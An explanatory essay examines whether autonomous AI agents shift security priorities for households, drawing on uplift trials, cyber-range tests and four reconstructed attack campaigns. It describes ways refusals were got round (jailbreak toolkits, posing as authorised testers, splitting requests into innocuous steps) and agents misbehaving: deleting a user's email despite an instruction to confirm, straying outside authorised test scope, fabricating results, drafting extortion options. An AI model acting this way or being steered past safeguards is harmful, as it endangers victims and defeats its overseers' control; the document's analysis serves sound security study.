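# Whether Autonomous AI Agents Change the Threat Model for Ordinary Users

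## Threat models, attack surfaces and the argument in question

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and uses tools to carry it out over many steps, with little human direction. People use agents to write software, sort mail and shop. Some people, including some who could not have done it themselves, also use them to break into computers. Security specialists disagree about what this means for private individuals.

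Most of the weaknesses in question are old, such as poor passwords, devices that no longer get updates, and people who click on the wrong link. Some argue that security advice should change even if these weaknesses stay the same, because good advice also depends on who can exploit a weakness and how much time, effort and money an attempt takes. Judging that argument requires a few terms from computer security.

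### Threat models

A threat model states what someone wants to protect, from whom, what those adversaries can do, how likely they are to try, and how much harm would follow. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the American standards institute, classes the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. *Your Security Plan*, a guide for private individuals from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights non-profit, uses six questions: what they want to protect, from whom, how likely an attempt is, how bad it would be if it succeeded, how much trouble they will take to prevent it, and who their allies are. The last question is included because one person's security overlaps with that of everyone they share things with.

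People already reason this way offline. EFF's *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), a one-page version of the guide, compares threat modeling to parking a car, when a driver considers how visible the valuables are and what tends to happen to cars on that street.

The question about likelihood matters most for what follows. It has two parts that are easily confused, namely whether an adversary can carry out a threat and whether they would. EFF notes that a mobile phone provider can read much of its customers' data, but the risk of its posting that data online to embarrass someone is low. In *Hey Siri, Find My Ex*, Eva Galperin (2025), EFF's director of cybersecurity, adapts the questions for victims of domestic abuse, where the abuser's wish to do harm is not in doubt. She replaces the question about likelihood with one about what the attacker is able to do.

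In this invented example, a bookkeeper named Ruth works at home and lives with her husband, Daniel, and their fifteen-year-old son. Their router is eight years old, and its manufacturer stopped issuing updates some time ago.

They want to protect Ruth's email account (whoever controls it can reset the passwords to nearly everything else), their savings, her clients' payroll files, and the family photographs, which are stored on one laptop with no backup. They worry about scammers who write to thousands of strangers at a time, a burglar who might take the laptop, Daniel's former wife (who still knows the answers to his security questions), and a boy at school who has fallen out with their son. They also list professional hackers.

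Scam messages arrive every week, and Daniel's former wife has got into one of his accounts before. An attack through the router looks unlikely. The bank might refund stolen money, but nobody can replace the photographs, and Ruth could lose clients if the payroll files leaked. They are willing to spend one evening and a modest sum, so they add a second login step to the email account, buy a backup disk, change Daniel's security answers and leave the router until next year.

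The plan is good, but it depends on nobody having both the ability to attack this family and a reason to do it. An attack is unlikely from a professional, who could probably get through the router but has no reason to bother, and from the boy at school, who has a reason but doesn't know how.

### Attack surface, vulnerability, exploit

An attack surface is the set of points where someone could try to enter a system, take data out of it or influence it. This wording is close to NIST's *attack surface* entry. Ruth and Daniel's attack surface includes their router, the login page of every account, three phones and a laptop. Researchers have formal ways to measure an attack surface, but a list is enough here.

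A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use at one of those points. UK Government Security's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* says such weaknesses occur in software, systems or processes. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, adds in *Vulnerability* that settings, design decisions and changes in a system's surroundings can cause them, as well as programming mistakes. The lexicon defines an exploit as software or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A vulnerability can therefore exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and the exploit may take years more to reach people who couldn't have written it.

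Security priorities are the order in which a defender spends limited money, time and attention on possible protections. They depend on the whole threat model, including the adversaries, so they can change even when the attack surface, which is a property of the system, does not. In EFF's example, a household should buy the best front-door lock it can get if break-ins are common, but an expensive lock is a poor use of money if they are rare.

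This happened on a large scale to owners of Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States. Many of the two companies' models lacked an immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting without the right key. *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports that immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two makes' 2015 models and 96% of other makes'. This made little difference for years, until videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media in 2021. In Wisconsin, one of the first states affected, insurers' losses from these thefts rose to more than 30 times their 2019 level.

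The cars had not changed, but the owner of an inexpensive Kia, who might reasonably never have thought about theft, now needed a steering-wheel lock, and the manufacturers worked with local police to supply them. By the second half of 2023, the rate of theft claims for Hyundais and Kias was more than 11 times what it had been in early 2020, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). The general rise in car theft during the pandemic can't account for much of this, since the rate was also more than eight times that of other brands.

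The companies began offering a software update to fix the weakness only in February 2023. Cars with the update had 53% fewer theft claims than cars without it. They also had 61% more vandalism claims, probably from thieves who broke in before finding out that the trick no longer worked, so the update could prevent a theft and still leave the owner with a broken window. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, the states alleged that thieves could easily get around the update, and the companies agreed to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the country.

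A similar thing happened online in 2010, when Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let anyone on a shared wireless network take over other people's logged-in accounts. They wanted to draw attention to a known flaw. Their *Firesheep, a day later* (2010) pointed out that it had been the subject of tools and papers since at least 2004. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Fleeced by Firesheep?* (2010) said the add-on made a known flaw easy to exploit. Esguerra and a co-author reported for EFF that, within days, more than 50,000 new users had installed a protective add-on that had been available for months.

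Both cases fit the argument about agents well, but they may be too simple. Each involved one method and one weakness, so people could see at once what to buy or install. An agent can try many methods in turn, so it is much less clear what the equivalent of a steering-wheel lock would be.

### What an agent adds

Someone who asks a chatbot about the state of a home network gets a written explanation, and must then find the right program, run it, interpret the error message and come back with another question. An agent runs the program itself, reads the result and tries something else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by its ability to make plans, adapt over several uncertain steps, and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files, acting on websites or handing work to other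 agents. It distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act.

Such products are already available to the public. ChatGPT Agent, one of the case studies in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), works on websites for its user from a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. OpenClaw, a free agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on the owner's own machine and can act without a request. According to *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. The same article describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. A chatbot that could only give advice about her inbox could not have deleted the email itself.

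An autonomous agent gives a person without training persistent technical capability, meaning that the person can use technical skills at any time without learning them, while the agent keeps working and retrying unattended. An agent-equipped user is a person without expertise who has such an agent.

Developers try to prevent harmful uses of this capability with guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Guardrails are much weaker on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, because anyone with the hardware can alter the model and run it without the developer's supervision. Estimates differ on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), calls them just as good, while Casper and colleagues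 put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A lag of that size may matter a good deal to a bank but probably matters less to a household whose router has gone years without an update.

An ordinary user can be a target, an attacker or the owner of an agent. Ruth is a target, and the boy at school is a possible attacker. Daniel becomes an owner if he installs an agent to deal with his mail, and other people may then try to misuse a powerful program that acts in his name. One person can have all three roles in the same week, but they still need separating because we can infer little about one role from evidence about another. For example, proof that a beginner can attack a company's server does not show that anyone will attack Ruth. Daniel's former wife is a further complication because she can do harm through the ordinary login screen, without an exploit.

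### The argument in four premises

Schneier's essay is the closest thing to a published statement of the argument. For most of history, he writes, skill (what a person knows how to do) and ability (what the person can get done with the tools available) were the same thing. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim may have been partly bravado, but their ability came from skill. "Script kiddies" ran tools written by others without understanding them, and as the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is widening the gap between skill and ability much faster. He also observes that the advice that the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued in response is what professionals have recommended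 for years, and that the agencies themselves call it more urgent rather than new.

Getting from there to Ruth and Daniel takes several steps.

1. Agents give people without expertise lasting technical ability.
2. Some of those people will use it to attack others.
3. They will attack weaknesses that already exist.
4. More attackers and cheaper attacks change which protections matter most.

The argument concludes that an ordinary user's security priorities change but the attack surface does not. This conclusion depends on some premises more than others. Even if no beginner ever took up crime, agents could still make attacks cheaper for existing criminals, which alone might change a household's priorities. The claim about the attack surface also requires that the household add nothing new for attackers to target, a premise missing from the list.

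On the first premise, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes non-experts who pay for a model's time instead of going through a security professional's long training, and so miss the ethics and technical judgement that come with that training. But an attack's success may depend on that technical judgement. Schneier grants that the models do better when skilled people use them, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, treats the time an attacker saves as depending partly on the operator's skill.

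The second premise is about people rather than machines. One specialist interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) expected that ease alone would tempt people who had never committed fraud. But technical difficulty may not be what had stopped them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an expert workshop where some participants said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, is being accepted. They said one gang had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

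For the third there is a suggestive case in Krebs on Security. Amazon described an apparently low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices through exposed access points and weak passwords, and who moved on whenever a target proved well defended. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise suggests that agents may not routinely discover new flaws but can carry out whole attacks faster than people. The difficulty is that AI has also become very good at finding flaws nobody knew about, with Casper and colleagues reporting a rise of over 1,000% in the number found in some critical software. (An undiscovered flaw does already exist, in a sense, so a good deal hangs on whether "exist" means "exist" or "are known".)

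The fourth premise is about cost. Criminals have favoured crude, uniform methods such as ransomware because studying each victim was too expensive, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts that agents will make that study cheap. A neat reply comes from an anonymous commenter on Schneier's essay, who argues that a defence that keeps out one script kiddie keeps out all of them, however many there are.

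The remaining assumption, which is unstated, is that the household adds nothing new. The objection is that an agent is itself a new point of attack. It is open, for example, to prompt injection, in which someone plants text for the agent to read and follow as an instruction. Krebs on Security quotes researchers at the firm Orca Security as saying that AI has created "one of the largest attack surfaces the internet has ever seen".

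## Technical ability without skill: what experiments show

The first premise is that agents give people without expertise lasting technical ability. It is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can give beginners a practice network and see how far they get. Beginners who had chatbots in 2025 mostly failed at the harder tasks. Agents completed the same tasks in 2026, but researchers rather than beginners were operating them, so the two results need to be interpreted together with care.

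### Skill, ability and professional norms

One way to tell skill from ability is to take the tools away. The members of L0pht would still have known how networks fail, but a script kiddie without scripts can do no more than an ordinary computer user.

Schneier thinks the difference between ability and skill matters partly because the long training of a doctor or an engineer also teaches a moral code. He argues that this is why so few doctors poison anyone and so few engineers blow up bridges. People with the ability but not the skill are often outsiders who don't belong to a profession or follow its rules.

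Some readers of the essay had other explanations for why so few doctors commit murder. One, posting as Winter, pointed out that medical students have to hide any dangerous impulses for a decade from teachers who may fail them. Another, Clive Robinson, thought that people who want to hurt others generally want to do it soon, so they never start medical training. On these accounts, training keeps bad people out more than it makes people good. Schneier's conclusion holds whichever explanation is right, because using an agent requires neither years of study nor passing examiners.

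The comparison with medicine is a little generous to hackers, though. Many hackers taught themselves, and the people who write ransomware are skilled but evidently have no such code of ethics. It is more certain that the long training limited the number of hackers.

There is also some evidence that an agent does not automatically follow its user's norms. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The study recruited 40 people, paired them by experience, and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours and the same limits on which machines they could touch. Actions outside those limits rose sharply among the people with the agent. The targets that the model treated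 as permissible could change during the work, sometimes because of what the person typed and sometimes because the agent kept exploring. These testers presumably did not want to break the rules, and someone who never learned the rules would have even less reason to notice an agent breaking them.

### What "persistent" means

"Persistent technical capability" covers four properties. The person doesn't need to learn anything, fatigue doesn't interrupt the attempts, the work continues while the person is asleep or at school, and the same help is available again the next day. Security specialists use "persistence" differently, to mean an intruder's hold on a machine after the first break-in. People could already get some of these four properties from a downloaded attack tool or a hired criminal.

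| Property | Downloaded tool | Hired criminal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning needed | Partly: the user must choose the right tool | Yes | Mostly: the user must install it and state a goal |
| Retries without tiring | Yes, but with the same method | Only while the money lasts | Yes, and with different methods |
| Runs unattended | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it sometimes stalls |
| Available again tomorrow | Until someone fixes the flaw it uses | If the customer can find and pay the same person | While the user has access to a model that will do the work |

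None of these properties is new on its own. A password-guessing program could run all night decades ago. The main difference is that an agent can change its approach when a tool fails, which used to take a skilled person. A script kiddie whose downloaded tool fails can only run it again or look for another one. A hired criminal can also change approach, but has to be paid, may cheat a customer who can hardly complain to the police, and could later testify.

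One commenter who strongly disagreed with Schneier's essay said the problem had always been scale rather than skill, because so many badly protected machines are connected to each other. The four properties matter on that view too, because more people can attack if no learning is needed, and the other three properties let each of them make more attempts.

According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that AI is making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs, but that the tools give the typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. This is compatible with the premise that agents give technical ability to people without skill. The typical attacker is not a beginner, so agents could still give a schoolboy some of the capabilities that the typical attacker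 already had.

### Beginners with chatbots

Uplift is the improvement in a person's results that comes from having AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a position paper, defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to do harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A fair comparison group therefore needs a search engine and ordinary software. Otherwise, the measured uplift will include what people could have done with those tools alone.

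The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned an uplift trial from the American research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of them access to AI and assigned the rest to control groups without it. The participants, who included novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains, or sequences of steps that make up a whole attack. The challenges involved working through a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and using vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

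Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Most of the estimates for finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

Chance can produce larger gaps between smaller groups. Suppose a hypothetical trial gave AI to 40 novices and not to another 40, and AI made no difference, so that on average half of each group would finish. Roughly one such trial in ten would show a gap of about 18 percentage points or more, in either direction. So the result for the easiest chain is weak evidence that chatbots helped novices, and it doesn't rule out that they helped a good deal. The harder chains are more informative. If chatbots had enabled novices to carry out those attacks, many of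 the novices would have finished, and even a small trial would have shown it.

Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. In Schneier's terms, the chatbots seem to have worked partly as tutors, adding a little skill and much less of the ability to do things without skill.

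Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures also exclude everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished. For example, if AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, the comparison would understate how much time it saved.

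Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages.

Users can get round refusals by splitting a harmful request into steps that look harmless on their own. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested this on eight tasks that a low-skilled opportunist might realistically attempt, each divided into steps that experts checked for feasibility. Ten models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, rarely refused the individual steps, even when the same models recognised the danger in a separate evaluation. Most of the models wrote complete, working code.

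The researchers then ran an experiment in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those who had code from a model got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and did better on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which estimated an effect for each task and then combined them, was less conclusive. It gave a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would outdo one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for this method. The experiment supports a real but modest gain of about one step in a task with several.

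Weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help. Still, the result is in the same direction as RAND's figures of 18 and 5.

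The results may also overstate what novices can do, because the researchers split the attack into small steps themselves. Knowing which steps add up to an attack is a large part of what an expert knows. A real beginner might not be able to ask for them in the right order, or at all, but an agent works them out itself.

### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than 20 dollars. The prompts were plain requests that showed no meaningful knowledge of computer security. The researchers monitored the agent lightly and stepped in to work around processes that had hung. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours,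 and even the technical ones struggled with the harder challenges.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were beyond non-experts in 2025. They point out that a script kiddie used to need malicious code from a better programmer even to exploit a well-known flaw, and an agent can now write and run that code on demand. They accept that installing the agent will put some people off, but a chatbot can explain how to install it.

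The difference between the trial and retest results can't be attributed to agents alone, because too much changed between the two. The models were newer, so some of the improvement might have appeared in a chatbot as well. The agent could run commands and see the results, while the chatbots could only advise. The retest also had no sample of human participants; RAND's own researchers operated the agent. However plain their prompts were, they knew that every challenge had a solution and could recognise a process that had hung. A beginner might ask for the wrong thing, believe a false report of success, or give up during the installation.

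The trial therefore measured how much better people do with a chatbot, and the retest checked whether an agent can do the work. According to a summary on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI in the same experiment. RAND has results from 2025 for people alone and people with chatbots, and results from 2026 for something close to AI alone. It has no results for novices using a 2026 agent.

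Such a group might do better or worse than the agent alone. In biology, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but that the models often scored even higher on their own. If something similar happened in the RAND trial, the participants weren't using the models' full abilities, and the models of 2025 were already better at hacking than the trial suggests.

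In the penetration-testing experiment, however, people made the agent better. Yu and colleagues also ran their agent alone, with the same model, the same limits and the same time, and it failed to get a foothold on any of the internal machines. More of the people who had the agent reached those machines than of the people who worked without it. But these were people with experience of the work, who could tell the agent when it was wasting its time. (The highest individual score went to someone who had no AI at all.)

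Some evidence suggests that experts gain more from agents than beginners do, which would weaken the premise that agents give technical ability to people without skill. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Agents made experienced teams much more productive, but the less-skilled teams that used them had weaker results. The figures come from the contest's organiser, Hack The Box, which sells security training and so has a commercial interest in showing that training still matters. The teams also seem to have chosen whether to use an agent, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways.

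Perhaps these results conflict less than they appear to. The user's skill hardly matters on a task the model can finish alone, and beginners have more to gain there because they start from nothing. When the model gets stuck, someone has to know enough to notice and suggest another approach. If this is right, the advantage of skilled users will move to harder tasks as models improve, while beginners become able to do more of the easier ones. RAND's studies would be an example, since the same challenges went from the second kind of task to the first in the six or so months between them.

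*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year as they hacked with an AI agent they had never used before. The aim was to match or beat 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. One participant isn't enough to show much about novices in general, and this one probably picked up some skill over the year.

What the average novice would do may not matter much for the argument about ordinary users. Even if most beginners would give up during installation, an agent is still useful to those attackers who do not. RAND's retest is strong evidence that people who persist can now carry out attacks they do not understand, at least against practice systems.

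### A network with no planted way in

RAND's challenges were puzzles with solutions, which a real network may not have. In December 2026 AISI reported on a test closer to real conditions, using a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

In April a model became the first to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range, Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberate route in. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The protections included separate sections for the office, management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on the machines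 to detect attacks, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models started with a computer connected to the network and no passwords, and were told to take control of the research section, with no hints about how.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

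These runs show much more clearly than RAND's retest did that models can keep working unattended and without tiring. A person would need most of a week to put in 42 hours of work. The models did it without help, and a specialist would charge far more than $429 for that much time.

Several of the conditions made the task easier. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step AISI had meant to require. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. It's less clear whether these last differences helped or hindered the models, since real employees can be tricked and forgotten equipment is often easy to break into. AISI thinks that a larger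 budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results further. Zero Energy did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker and, like RAND's retest, included no novices.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks turned off, which is the most important condition for an ordinary user. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on, as they are for the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

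That is a large improvement, but a refusal matters less to someone who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An attack like the one on Zero Energy would also require the model to keep complying for many hours. So the public version of GPT-6 Astra probably helps a beginner much less than AISI's version would, although anyone can avoid OpenAI's safeguards by using an open-weight model.

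### Targets that do not fight back

A more general objection is that the targets in nearly all of these experiments are passive. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. In a real company, someone might notice strange activity in the third hour and disconnect the affected machines before the agent could finish in the fifteenth.

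Sperisen and colleagues take the objection seriously. They think every good model will soon pass tests on passive systems, and that useful tests will need active defenders, even though those tests are much more expensive and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They add that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attack alone can't measure.

Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggest that the objection has some merit. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94%. On evasion (avoiding detection), the scores were 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. This seems inconsistent with its record on Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened, but "hardened"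 has no fixed meaning and the targets were different. Comparing two models can't establish a trend, but if models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, having someone watch for intrusions is quite valuable.

Most households, including Ruth and Daniel's, have nobody who would notice odd traffic on the router, so in this respect a passive test is more realistic for them than for a bank. Their email and savings are better protected, because the companies that hold those accounts can look for suspicious logins and block them. The objection is therefore more reassuring about the family's online accounts than about the equipment in their house.

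Households are also less likely to clean up properly after a break-in. During RAND's retest, one model built on another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A family that changes its passwords after an intrusion but leaves the router as the intruder left it could give the next attacker the same advantage.

Zero Energy had many machines and services, any of which might have contained a mistake. A home with a few up-to-date devices may give a distant attacker almost nothing to exploit, however good the agent is, so success against a company's network is poor evidence of success against a home like that. But Ruth and Daniel's router has had no updates for years, and Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The family left the router until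 next year partly because the boy at school wouldn't know how to exploit it, but an agent may now be able to do that for him.

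## Whether ability turns into attacks: recorded cases and criminal forums

The experiments show that an agent can carry out attacks its user does not understand, but the researchers chose the targets and set the tasks, so we can't tell from them whether anyone will ask an agent to do this. The second premise, that some newly able people will attack others, needs evidence from real crime. In 2026 investigators reconstructed several campaigns in which apparently unskilled people used AI to break into large numbers of computers. But a large study of criminal forums found that AI was helping beginners very little.

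### Four campaigns

In June 2026 someone whose server had been hacked gave the intruder's files to OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the intruder had been attacking others from the server, mainly through Claude Code and to a limited extent through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both agents ran on the server, so the files included logs of more than 1,000 sessions, with everything the man had typed.

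The attacker typed little; a typical request was "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude would then look for exposed services, identify likely flaws, write code to exploit them and collect the data. The attacker got into at least 14 companies. After each success, Claude drafted a report that explained how it had got in and estimated the data's value in dollars. The models objected mostly at this stage, since a genuine security tester has no reason to sell what he finds, but the attacker eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling the access.

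It isn't clear that he made any money. He tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that OALABS found no evidence that he had sold the companies' data or used it for extortion. OALABS identified him from a CV he had asked Claude to help with, which gave his full name, location and education. It believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

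In November SOCRadar, a company that sells information about online threats, found a server whose user had left his home directory open to the internet. The user, whom SOCRadar called BabidiGhost, ran an agent called Hermes with a set of instructions and programs that overrode the model's refusals. In nine days he gave it 1,801 orders in plain, misspelt French. One order, quoted in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026), was for 13 tidy files of 1,000 records each, including bank account numbers.

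The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar looked closely at 14 of them and found that the agent had breached two, partly breached three, failed against four, and only gathered information about the other five. The main thefts were an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from Belgian town halls, according to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026). The insurer had not fixed a 2023 flaw in Metabase, a program companies use to view their databases, and a weak administrator password protected the town halls' files. At other targets, a second login step or a list of permitted addresses kept the agent out. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 of its attack scripts.

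Those nine days were a small part of the campaign. SOCRadar then examined the server the agent ran on, and reported in *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) that the agent had taken over 1,093 Metabase servers in four weeks, about one in 18 of the 19,979 it tried. The recorded bill for the model was about $27, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026). The agent also took control of video-conferencing equipment at a United Nations office in Kenya and of the accounts system at a French local government body. The agent made up results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only the break-ins it had evidence for.

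Some of the victims were private individuals. The stolen insurance records included social security and bank account numbers. The operation also delivered 7,647 emails in Belgium demanding payment of a fake fine, and captured the details of at least seven payment cards. If all seven came from those emails, fewer than one recipient in a thousand gave card details.

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found another campaign in October by searching the internet for copies of Cairn that their users had left open by mistake. Cairn is a free platform on which several agents work on a problem together. Fagerland could watch about two dozen copies being used for crime. The most prolific user, a Chinese-speaking hacker, broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to Reuters' *How one hacker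 used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026).

The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters story, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites from late September and that a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the cost at $5,000, or about $50 for each success. In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had used a subtle flaw in it to run their own commands. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and another victim,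 the appliance company SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information.

The remaining campaign, which Amazon described in February, targeted more than 600 firewalls. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker spoke Russian and reached at least 55 countries within five weeks. One AI service wrote most of the tools and planned the attacks, and another advised on getting deeper into a network. The attacker once gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining machines. Amazon could describe this request, so it had evidently seen the attacker's own records. The AI seems to have worked partly as an adviser, so this campaign is weaker evidence about autonomous agents than the other three.

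### How much skill the attackers had

Investigators described three of these four people as low-skilled, all but the Chinese-speaking hacker. The evidence is more mixed than that description suggests.

| Campaign | Signs of little skill | Signs of some skill |
|---|---|---|
| 14 companies | Vague requests full of typing errors; gave the agent his CV | Routinely stole and reused other people's copies of Claude |
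| BabidiGhost | Could not find his own output files; left his home directory open | Ran at least 15 virtual servers; carried on after losing access to a model |
| More than 100 company websites | Left Cairn open to view | Named preferred tactics in the instructions |
| More than 600 firewalls | Gave up on well-defended targets; Amazon saw limited technical ability | Combined two AI services; had a full map of a victim's network |

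The man in Addis Ababa copied Claude onto the hacked server instead of installing it. The copy came from a set that had belonged to a software developer, and he had archives of other stolen copies. To steal an agent, someone first has to get into the computer it is on. He may have broken in himself, bought access, or used an agent he already had. A complete beginner would have struggled to break in alone. He also knew that the models would usually cooperate if he claimed to be doing research or testing security with permission. Across all those sessions, there were only nine recorded policy violations for Claude and one for Codex.

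SOCRadar first rated BabidiGhost as low-skilled, then raised this to "low-to-moderate skill" a week later after seeing more evidence. In September, it had found a skilled French-speaking group, BlackHatSect0r, using the toolkit his agent came from. SOCRadar's first report treated him as a separate and much weaker user of the same tools, but its second lists BlackHatSect0r among the names he used himself. He may have borrowed the name for prestige, but it's now less certain how much of the campaign's success depended on skilled people.

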